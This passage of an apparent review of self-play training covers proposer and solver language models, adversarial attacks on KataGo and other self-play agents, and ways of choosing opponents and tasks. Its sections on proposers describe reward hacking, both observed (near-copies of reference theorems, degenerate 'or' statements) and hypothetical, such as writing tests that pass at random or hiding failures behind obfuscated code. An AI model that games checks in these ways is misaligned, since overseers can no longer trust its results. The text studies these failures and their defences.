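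The remedy was a third role, the Guide, a copy of the starting model that scored each new problem from 0 to 1 for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward became the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. With the Guide, the share of "or" statements stayed close to that of the original theorems.

Bailey and colleagues chose the flaws that the Guide penalizes. They did a long trial run, read the problems it produced, identified flaws and instructed the Guide to mark them down, in effect automating a human inspection. The Guide stayed frozen during training, but they expect it would have to be trained too if the target problems were much harder.

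| Training method | Result on the original theorems |
|---|---|
| Proposer with the Guide | Best; heading for 67.1% solved |
| Proposer without the Guide | Heading for 65.5% |
| Proposer that never learns | Worse, but better than having no proposer |
| Proposer that cannot see the unsolved theorems | No better than having no proposer |

The percentages come from curves fitted to the results, and the fitted end points varied by about 1.1% when the researchers dropped half the data. The Guide's benefit is therefore real but small, and seeing the unsolved theorems mattered more. Even the degenerating proposer did better than the frozen one, whose limited range of problems the solver soon mastered.

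With the Guide, the model eventually proved more of the theorems than a version almost a hundred times larger did with four attempts at each. So a loop with a known tendency to degenerate can still be very useful if somebody manages it.

### How a proposer can win at the solver's expense

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, argue that a clever enough proposer would always end up earning reward without teaching the solver anything. A chess player gains by playing better chess, but the proposer gains by keeping the solve rate near the value that earns it the most reward, whether or not the solver learns.

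Their own system trains a model to plant bugs in real software projects and then repair them. The proposer also supplies the tests that decide whether a repair works, which gives it plenty of room to cheat:

- It could write a test that ignores the repair and passes at random, say a quarter of the time.
- If tests have to give the same result every time, it could calculate the result from a scrambled version of the solver's code. The same code then always gets the same result, but nobody can predict what it will be.
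- If the tests are off limits, it could hide random failures in the program and make the code too confusing for anyone to find them.

A gate that runs everything twice would often catch the first trick but never the second.

A less powerful proposer could pick one kind of task and keep adjusting its difficulty. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can add digits whenever the solver improves. The solve rate stays at the ideal level for the proposer, but the solver learns little except multiplication. Wei and colleagues call this the tunnel-vision challenger.

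They describe these strategies as theoretical, not as things their model did. The long "or" statements in the Lean experiment look like a real case of tunnel vision, with length in place of the extra digits.

They in effect advise doing less self-play. They would base the tasks on large, varied collections of real code and keep the proposer close to its original instructions, so that it never gets good enough at the game to ruin it. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's ordinary language without fresh human text. Their model trained for only 150 steps and gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software issues. It stayed ahead of the same model trained on human-written issues.

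### Rewarding usefulness instead of difficulty

If difficulty is easy to fake, the obvious alternative is to reward the proposer for tasks that help the solver learn. Training a copy of the solver on each batch of tasks would measure this directly, but it takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses an estimate that takes less.

Every worked solution implies a small change to the solver's weights that would make that solution more likely. CompassPlay calculates the direction of this change for the proposed task, $g$, and for a set of reference problems that represent what the solver should become good at, $g_{\text{ref}}$. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

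$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if learning the task would move the solver in exactly the same direction as the reference problems would, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and negative if the task would move the solver the wrong way. Tasks that the solver always or never solves are still ineligible.

In an Absolute Zero setup with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics result is uncertain because the three CompassPlay runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. CompassPlay also needs more computation, and when both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, its lead was only about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

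The new reward also created a new exploit. In Lean, the reference was the proof of an existing theorem, and the proposer could see that theorem. A copy of the theorem aligned with it best, so the proposer learned to copy it, often changing only the names. By round 75, 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies. Under the plain difficulty reward, copying had fallen below 1% by round 40.

Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original brought copying below 0.5%. The corrected version solved as many theorems as the difficulty reward with 40% less computation, but after 150 rounds the totals were close, at 2,031 and 2,010. Each Lean method had only one run. Copying was not an issue in the coding experiment, where the proposer never saw the reference problems.

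*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to estimate how useful an environment is. Its proposer writes an interactive environment as code, along with a hint, and earns the difference between the solver's scores with and without the hint. If the solver averages 0.75 with the hint and 0.25 without it, the proposer earns 0.5. The proposer earns nothing for an impossible environment, because the hint doesn't help, or for a trivial one, because the solver doesn't need it. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat training on the best fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight tests.

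In principle, this reward has a loophole too. A game that requires a secret password and includes a hint revealing it would earn the maximum reward but teach the solver nothing. The proposer also writes the code that decides whether the solver has succeeded, so the checker is no longer independent of the learner. An overseer would have to inspect the environments as well as the scores.

### How these failures compare with the older ones

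The standard proposer reward guards against disengagement by giving no reward for a task that always defeats the solver. Cartlidge and Bullock similarly gave lower fitness to parasites that won too often.

The defence can fail if the solver becomes too predictable. Bailey and colleagues tried a common training algorithm that made their solver give nearly the same response on every attempt at a problem. Almost all its solve rates were 0 or 1, so the proposer received no reward and stopped learning, and the system did no better than one without a proposer. A different learning rule for the solver kept its attempts varied and prevented this failure.

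This resembles disengagement, except that neither side has to be ahead. The solver might reliably solve half the tasks and reliably fail the rest. In Counting Ones, a population without selection lost its ones through random mutation, whereas a language model whose attempts all earn the same reward tends to stop improving rather than get worse, because that reward doesn't push it in any direction.

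Partial credit is another defence. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer first carries out its own task and saves checkpoints along the way. If eight attempts all fail but some reach more checkpoints than others, the solver can still learn from the difference. On AppWorld, which tests agents on operating everyday apps, the paper's 30-billion-parameter model completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 62.7% for a model trained on human-written tasks.

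The false consensus in the ungated runs resembles a mediocre stable state, particularly Pollack and Blair's example of a student and teacher who both do well by avoiding hard questions. Both roles can earn high rewards without accomplishing anything useful. But the result here was much worse than mediocre, with accuracy in Python falling from 14% to under 1%. In backgammon, the rules still determine who won, so even a lazy pair of players plays real games. Under the agreement reward, the solver's own answers determine what counts as winning.

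The stagnation under a strict gate is a closer match, as is a pattern that Yu and colleagues show for repeated self-training on mathematics. A small model's average score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 in three rounds, and further rounds added little or lowered it. However, these plateaus may occur because a single model can only write problems it is able to think of, whereas two well-matched populations can get stuck even when the same learning method could reach better strategies.

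### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that which tasks enter training matters more than how the system scores them. Removing the gate in Python lowered their models' scores by more than 60 points, while the better rewards in the other experiments added only a few. Wei and colleagues' bug-repair experiment also supports this conclusion. Their model did almost as well when they dropped the solve rate from the reward and rewarded the proposer only for passing the validity checks. They suspect that the solve rate, a single noisy number, gives the proposer too little information about how to write a better bug.

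CompassPlay's comparison points the same way. A model whose proposer role received no training at all scored 48.0% on mathematics, against 47.7% with the usual difficulty reward. On coding the difficulty reward was ahead by about 2 points. (The untrained proposer was tested in only one run.)

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from formal verification. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) had a model write precise specifications for Rust programs. The solver then had to write a program and prove that it met the specification for every permitted input. Ordinary software tests try only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass them.

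They removed the two kinds of check separately. Without the filter on specifications, just over half of the proposals were invalid, which doubled the computation but did not reduce accuracy, because no solution to an invalid specification could pass the verifier. Without the check on solutions, the success rate fell from 66% to 32% on one test and more than halved on the other two. By comparison, removing the difficulty labels from the proposer's instructions lowered the scores by an average of 5.6%.

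These results are compatible. Training collapses when bad examples can earn reward, and it makes little difference whether a task filter or a sound answer checker keeps them out. The filter was necessary for Python because even a sound checker can't grade answers to a question with no fixed answer. Pu and colleagues are right that adjusting the reward is a poor substitute for keeping bad examples out, but their gate also relied on running the programs, so their result does not show that a model can safely grade itself in fields without a similar check.

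Once the bad examples are gone, the proposer's reward and instructions start to matter, because a validity check accepts convoluted statements full of "or" clauses as well as useful lemmas. Their effects are smaller, but short experiments probably understate them, since the Lean problems took millions of outputs to degenerate. A useful next test would be to repeat the ungated Python runs with a reward of zero for unsolved tasks, and to run the gated ones for as long as the Lean experiment.

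## Testing finished players with trained attackers

An overseer can look for weaknesses in a Go program by freezing it and training an attacker solely to beat it. The frozen program is in effect part of the environment, so the attacker has a fixed target. This kind of testing is useful because no checker can certify that a program plays Go well against every possible opponent, whereas a proof checker can reject a wrong proof whoever wrote it.

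### Exploitability

A policy's exploitability is what the best reply wins beyond the value of the game, meaning the average result when both sides play perfectly. That value is zero in rock-paper-scissors, so exploitability there is just the best reply's average score:

$$\max\,(q_S - q_P,\;\; q_R - q_S,\;\; q_P - q_R)$$

The three terms are the scores of rock, paper and scissors against a player who throws them with probabilities $q_R$, $q_P$ and $q_S$.

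| Policy | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of the others | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in large games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that finding the exact best reply means working through the whole game tree, and Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states. A trained attacker can replace the best reply, but it may do worse and can never do better. Suppose an attacker faces the half-rock policy and learns to throw paper half the time and rock the other half. It averages 0.125 a round, which shows that exploitability is at least 0.125, though the true figure is 0.25.

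Timbers and colleagues tested their learned attacker in games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, and its winnings converged to the true value. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how close an attacker's winnings get to the true exploitability in Go.

### Robots that lost to an opponent on the floor

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked the simulated wrestlers and penalty takers that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They also attacked a pair of players from a game in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The attacker that replaced it, called an *adversarial policy*, won 86% of the time without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps,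 less than 3% of what the original players had trained for.

The runner lost because of what it saw of the attacker. When Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from it, the runner won 99% of the games. But the runner did worse against the ordinary blocker when it couldn't see the blocker's position. The blocker then won 78% of the time instead of 47%.

Mere strangeness was not enough to cause the falls, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. The attacker had found particular postures that set off bad movements. (Penalty kicks were different. There, random or motionless goalkeepers won as many as 30–50% of games, so some of the kickers were fragile against almost anything unfamiliar.)

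The method did not work everywhere. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three humanoid wrestlers fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle the attacker, but against the other two the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents. The attacker also did poorly in games between four-legged "ants". Gleave and colleagues think this is because an ant's body gives the attacker fewer joint positions to confuse its opponent with. An ant is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

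Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker, which won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

These robots were clumsy compared with people, so one could suspect that the weaknesses would disappear in a stronger player.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

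Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that idea on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is usually measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program considers for each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

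The attacker used a network and search similar to KataGo's, with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. When its search reached a position where KataGo would move, it used KataGo's network instead of its own to choose the move. It started from random weights and trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later versions and more search.

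The first attack took 20 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules KataGo had trained with. KataGo would often have been winning by human conventions, so the attack's success was partly a quirk of the scoring. A rule against premature passing stopped the attack completely.

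Wang and colleagues then attacked KataGo with that rule in place, and the second attack exposed a real misjudgement. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, as an amateur easily would, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

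This *cyclic attack* won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, a 97% win rate means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

The attacker loses to amateurs, amateurs lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the attacker, so no single rating could predict all three results.

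Other Go programs shared the weakness. Without any further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but its search was still simulating KataGo's moves instead of its new opponents'. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

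KataGo's developer had seen signs of the problem earlier. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalled that the weakness in ring-shaped groups was first noticed in about 2020 or 2021, and that other programs he tested shared it. The trained attacker later showed that an opponent could force such positions in nearly every game.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting some of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. These made up 0.08% of games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own by training new attackers against each defended player (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

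| Player | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo May 2023, practice positions | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, practice positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo May 2024, practice positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
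| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the new one was built from. Wang and colleagues had put the first figure at 14%, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute. The win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different starting points and different amounts of compute.

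All the attacks in the table are cyclic. KataGo had learned from the practice positions to handle the rings it had seen, but not rings of a different size or with different stones inside. People can barely tell these variations apart and find them equally easy to deal with.

Another attacker used a new strategy to win 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to recapture, but the attacker had arranged the stones so that recapturing would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which Go forbids. This attack worked less well against deeper search.

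The second defence trained the player and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the player trained with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved player. The final player could beat all the earlier attackers, and those results alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. But the ninth attacker still won most games at 4,096 visits. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate players won 81% of games at 512 visits, with 5% of the player's compute.

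The defence also seems to have weakened the player in ordinary games, since the final version lost 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 network when both used the same amount of search. More rounds might help, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go player with a *transformer*, which can relate any point on the board directly to any other. It reached about the level of top human players, but a cyclic attack beat it too. The attack's compute looks high in the table relative to the player's because the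 player had only 563 GPU-days of training, while adapting the existing attacker took about 409.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

These win rates are out of date, because the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a note from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, KataGo has since released transformer networks as well. The old figures don't show how an attacker would fare against any of these. The new networks' higher ratings don't show that they resist attack, since the ratings come only from games against other KataGo networks, which the site warns may inflate them slightly. The switch to transformers doesn't show it either, because an attacker also beat the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained.

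In July 2026, South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천병혁, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly and won the last by 11.5 points. The terms favoured him heavily. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that he had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns.

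The match is weak evidence for or against exploits. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that filled much of the board early and then protected his lead, which is sensible play against any stronger opponent. So one of the world's best players needed a two-stone start to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, while the researcher using the cyclic attack had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. The bots and conditions differed, but the gap suggests that a program's general strength is a poor guide to its worst-case play.

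### Why self-play left the weakness in place

In self-play, the same network judges the position for both sides. If it wrongly rates a large ring as safe, the ring's owner has no reason to defend it and the opponent has no reason to attack it. The game then ends without a capture, which appears to confirm the rating. To correct the error, one copy would have to spend many moves on an attack that its own network rates as hopeless.

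This is the kind of overspecialisation that Bucci and Pollack described, in which players neglect a skill that their current opponents don't test. A trained attacker exposes this weakness because it has its own network and is rewarded for beating this one player, whether or not it plays good Go.

A network can evidently acquire the cyclic weakness without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks only on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games of the cyclic attack, they put the chance of a successful attack at 70% for the purely convolutional network and 24% for one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, now that a transformer has failed too, but large rings are presumably also rare in human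 games. Both kinds of training may therefore lack examples of them. The design of the network seems to matter as well, though recorded games can't show how the mixed network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

KataGo later trained on many cyclic positions and still lost to variations on them, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. KataGo learned something narrower than the principle people learn from a few examples and apply to rings of any shape.

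### Is the test fair?

Trained attackers can have access that a normal opponent would not. Wang and colleagues' attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and play a frozen copy any number of times. This access helps overseers test their own systems, because they want to find faults with as little effort as possible. It is more of a concern when estimating the threat from outsiders. But Gleave and colleagues' attackers had access only to their opponents' actions. Anyone can download KataGo, and the human who beat the bot on the public server had no access to its network. An attack developed on an open program can thus work on a closed one, although the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that someone may have to adapt it.

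Freezing the player is a more serious limitation. A person who lost to the same trick ten times would change something, and a program that kept learning might too. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep learning in this way. But the limitation is less serious because developers commonly release systems with fixed weights. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a system and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

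The other complaint, that such positions never come up in normal play, is nearly true. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. The weaknesses matter very little to someone who wants an ordinary game analysed.

How often a position comes up depends on who is playing. Large rings were rare because nobody was trying to make them, and they became common once an opponent gained from them. An overseer who estimated the risk from past games would have put it close to zero. Similarly, a record of the first 300 million games of hide-and-seek would have contained no box surfing. A rare position could also become common within a training run, because each learner earns reward for finding whatever its opponents handle badly. Some trainers therefore add attackers to the training opponents.

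### What a failed attack proves

Tseng and colleagues' results show that a failed attack can be weak evidence that a player is secure. One attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate against the player from the nine-round arms race at 4,096 visits, while another won 59% of its games against the same player at the same number of visits.

Several of the attackers in the arms race also did badly against the players they had trained to beat. The ninth attacker later beat all these players, so Tseng and colleagues could tell that the earlier attackers hadn't failed because the players were strong. Those attackers had probably got stuck during training.

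Testing a defence with an old attack gives even weaker evidence that the defence works. The original cyclic attacker lost all 50 of its games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits, but that result is compatible with a true win rate of almost 6%. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

A failed attack is more informative if the same method has succeeded on a similar player. An overseer could first run the attack on an older version with a known weakness. If the attacker beats that version but fails against the new one, even from several starting points and with a larger budget, the weakness has probably become harder to exploit. It may still be there, and the test doesn't show whether the new version has other kinds of weaknesses.

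A successful attack also puts an upper limit on the computation needed to beat the player. We can't infer a lower limit from a failed attack, because a better method might succeed with a fraction of the computation.

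## Choosing opponents and tasks: controlled comparisons

KataGo's training opponents almost never attacked its large rings, so it had little chance to learn to defend them. Trainers can choose other opponents or tasks, and several experiments have varied this choice while keeping most other things the same. These experiments mostly measure whether the learners keep improving. There is much less evidence on whether the choice of opponents can stop learners from exploiting the simulator, and some choices that help learners improve probably make exploits more likely.

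### Four ways to pick a robot's opponents

In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four methods on simulated predator and prey robots, small discs in a walled arena three metres square. A predator has 1,000 time steps to touch its prey. The prey's score is the fraction of that time it survives, and the predator's score is 1 minus the prey's. The researchers made the prey about 18% faster so that neither side would always win.

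Every robot had the same kind of neural network and evolved in the same way. In each generation, the algorithm made 40 slightly altered copies of a parent, played each copy against ten opponents, and shifted the parent's weights towards those of the more successful copies. The methods differed mainly in where the opponents came from:

- Archive saves the best robot of every generation in a *hall of fame*, an idea that Rosin and Belew introduced in 1997, and draws opponents from it at random.
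- Maxsolve\* limits the hall of fame to 25,000 robots. Once it is full, the method discards robots that never do better than some other saved robot against opponents from ten different periods of the run.
- Archive\* evolves ten separate lines of predators and ten of prey, which all contribute to shared archives. Opponents therefore come from several families.
- Generalist has no archive. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, and every 20 generations it picks ten of each, copies them and trains the copies against ten opponents. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents, and a copy replaces one of the worst robots only if it does better.

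The last step is meant to catch changes that help against the ten training opponents but hurt against the other 70.

Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each method ten times, for 75 billion time steps a run. They took the best predator and the best prey from each run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey.

| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
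| Maxsolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist predators caught their prey 290 steps sooner on average than the Archive predators, counting an escape as 1,000 steps. Generalist was significantly better than every other method for both predators and prey, and Archive\* was significantly better than Archive. The difference between Maxsolve\* and Archive could have been chance. All four methods made progress overall, but only Generalist did so in every phase of the run. With the others, the robots sometimes got worse before improving again, so keeping old opponents reduced backsliding but didn't eliminate it.

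Two of the Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods. Another Generalist predator was effective in general but helpless against one prey, which moved back and forth and made the predator spin in place. A prey from an Archive\* run also fooled a predator, by circling it counterclockwise and drawing the same avoidable attack every time. The spinning predator and the prey that fooled it came from different runs, so they had never met in training. Nolfi and Pagliuca say that the champions were rarely fooled, but they looked only at matches between champions. Training an attacker against one predator, the method that beat KataGo, might well have exposed more such weaknesses.

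The experiment doesn't show which part of Generalist made the difference. Besides the final test, Generalist has a much larger population and picks its opponents differently. According to the text, it picks them for variety, but the printed algorithm takes the ten that do best against the robots in training. Running Generalist without the final test would help separate these explanations. Archive and Archive\* are easier to compare, since the main difference is the number of lines that supply opponents.

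The four methods do not include the simplest form of coevolution, which has no archive or final test. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) includes a plain algorithm called Vanilla, which made no lasting progress in five runs. Its two more elaborate algorithms kept improving for at least 80,000 generations.

### AlphaStar's league

A hall of fame contains only the best players of each generation, so it can leave out useful opponents that are weak in general. The attacker that beat KataGo, for example, loses to amateurs.

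AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top human league in the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against opponents of this kind. Vinyals and colleagues described its training in 2019. All the learners began as networks that imitated human games, and frozen copies of them joined a growing *league* of opponents. There were three types:

- *Main agents* were the players DeepMind wanted to produce. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% were against old main agents they could no longer beat and old main exploiters.
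- *Main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents and nobody else.
- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that the whole league handled badly.

When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games, or ran out of training time, a frozen copy of it joined the league. A main exploiter then returned to its starting point, an agent trained to imitate humans, and a league exploiter did so a quarter of the time. Without these resets, an exploiter might gradually turn into another all-round player and stop targeting particular weaknesses.

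The league drew some past opponents more often than others. One rule weighted each opponent by $(1-x)^k$, where $x$ is the learner's probability of beating it. With $k=2$, an opponent that the learner beats 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.01, and one that it beats 10% of the time gets 0.81, so the learner practises mostly against the opponents it beats least often. For main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, the league used $x(1-x)$ instead, which favours evenly matched opponents.

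The researchers tested parts of the design on a smaller scale, with one map, one pairing of the game's three races and less training. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' ratings and made the league as a whole harder to exploit. Agents trained only against their latest copy also had a high rating, but they were more likely to lose to their own earlier versions. Someone who compared only the ratings could easily have concluded that training against old opponents was unnecessary.

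*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) provides some separate evidence for resets. In its battle game, two sides take turns evolving strategies against 100 opponents from the other side's last turn. Some versions of the algorithm started each new generation with strategies from earlier ones. Starting from scratch produced new strategies more steadily, and the players performed about as well. A version that selected only for performance, not variety, was among the weakest. The researchers ran each version only three times.

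Training against exploiters can still leave a player with weaknesses, because the player learns to resist only the attacks that its exploiters find. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go used a similar method, and a new attacker still beat the final player in most games at the lower search setting.

### Why a few opponents may not be enough

Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that many real games are shaped like a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width represents the variety of strategies at that level that beat each other in loops. Very weak and near-perfect players have few such loops, while players in between have very many. The researchers prove that Go contains a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

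A modified version of rock-paper-scissors shows why this matters for the choice of opponents. Each player has a skill level and a favourite throw. The winning margin is the difference in skill, plus 3 for the player with the better throw. Suppose the training opponents are a rock player and a paper player, both with skill 3. A new paper player with skill 2 beats the rock player by 2 and loses to the paper player by 1, so its average margin is 0.5. A trainer would accept it as an improvement, although its skill is lower.

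If we add a scissors player with skill 3, the new player loses to it by 4, which brings the average margin down to −1. The opponents now include all three throws, so the advantages and disadvantages cancel, and the average margin is exactly the difference in skill.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove a related result for their model. If the training population contains every strategy in one layer of the spinning top, any player that beats them all must belong to a higher layer. In their experiments, small populations tended to cycle between strategies in the wide middle part, while large enough ones improved past it. But nobody can store $2^{1000}$ opponents, and AlphaStar's league produced almost 900 players in 44 days. A real league can only sample the possible strategies, so the trainer has to hope that a player who holds up against the sample will also hold up against the rest.

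*Governing Strategic Dynamics* tests about the smallest possible archive, a single long-lived opponent called a marker. A player's score comes partly from the marker and partly from its current opponents, and the marker changes only when the players meet certain conditions. The researchers tried this in generalised rock-paper-scissors games with up to 1,000 throws and measured how far the players ended up from equilibrium. The percentages here are calculated from the paper's average starting and final distances.

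| Number of throws | Change in distance with the marker | Change with the same algorithm and no marker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −99% | +12% |
| 100 | −62% | +8% |
| 1,000 | −4% | +1% |

Without the marker, the players drifted away from equilibrium in all three games. With it, they nearly solved the smallest game, but it helped little in the largest. There, a method that builds up a set of strategies ended about ten times closer to equilibrium. This fits the idea that bigger games need more opponents, but the largest game also had less than twice the training budget of the middle one, so the players may just have needed more time.

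### Choosing tasks by regret

When a trainer chooses tasks instead of opponents, an impossible task is the equivalent of an opponent that always wins. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, a method that avoids impossible tasks by training three learners. One designs mazes, and the other two, called the protagonist and the antagonist, both try to solve them. The designer earns an estimate of the protagonist's *regret*, which is how much better it could have done:

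$$\text{regret} \approx \text{antagonist's score} - \text{protagonist's score}$$

The designer earns nothing for an impossible maze, where both solvers score zero, or for a maze that both can easily solve. It earns the most for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, and the antagonist's success proves that a solution exists. A designer rewarded simply for making the protagonist fail tended to build mazes with no solution. PAIRED's protagonists were also better at unfamiliar mazes than those trained on random ones. SPADE's reward for language models uses the same idea, with a hint in place of the second solver.

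One way PAIRED can stagnate is for the antagonist to do no better than the protagonist. The estimated regret is then zero, however much both have left to learn. This resembles disengagement, since the designer no longer has a signal to follow.

The second problem remains even if the designer knows the true regret, as Beukman and colleagues explained in 2024. Suppose the exit is behind one of two identical doors, and the solver can try only one. A solver that knew the right door would score 1, but a real solver can guarantee an average of only 0.5, by choosing at random, so its worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5. If another kind of maze has a regret of 0.3 that practice could eliminate, a designer that always picks the highest regret will keep building two-door mazes, and the solver won't learn to solve the others. Beukman and colleagues propose moving on to other tasks once the highest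 regret can't fall further, while preserving what the solver has already learned.

### Choosing tasks by learnability

A simpler rule needs only one solver. If the solver succeeds at a task with probability $p$, the task's *learnability* is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the solver succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and zero when it always fails or always succeeds. AlphaStar's league used the same expression to find evenly matched opponents.

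In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues found that the regret estimates used by later methods tracked the solver's success rate more closely than true regret. As a result, solvers spent much of their time on tasks they had already mastered. Choosing tasks with high learnability worked better in their maze and navigation tests.

Learnability also has a practical advantage over the usual reward for proposers. With eight attempts, that reward favours tasks with a success rate of about 26%. If the trainer instead estimates learnability from the share of successes in $n$ attempts, the average estimate is

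$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,p(1-p).$$

With eight attempts, every estimate is on average an eighth too low, but the best success rate is still 50%.

Unfortunately, the two-door maze gets the highest possible learnability. A program that prints one of two results at random does too, if the solver always guesses the same one. A success rate of 50% can mean that the solver is halfway to mastering a task or that there is nothing to master, and the formula gives both cases the same score. A trainer who chooses tasks this way therefore still needs something like the data gate that removed unpredictable Python programs.

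### The link with reduced virulence

Cartlidge and Bullock's fitness formula for parasites, published two decades earlier, contains the same curve. When they set the virulence $\lambda$ to 0.5, a parasite with relative score $x$ has a fitness of

$$f(x, 0.5) = \frac{2x}{0.5} - \frac{x^2}{0.25} = 4x - 4x^2 = 4x(1-x).$$

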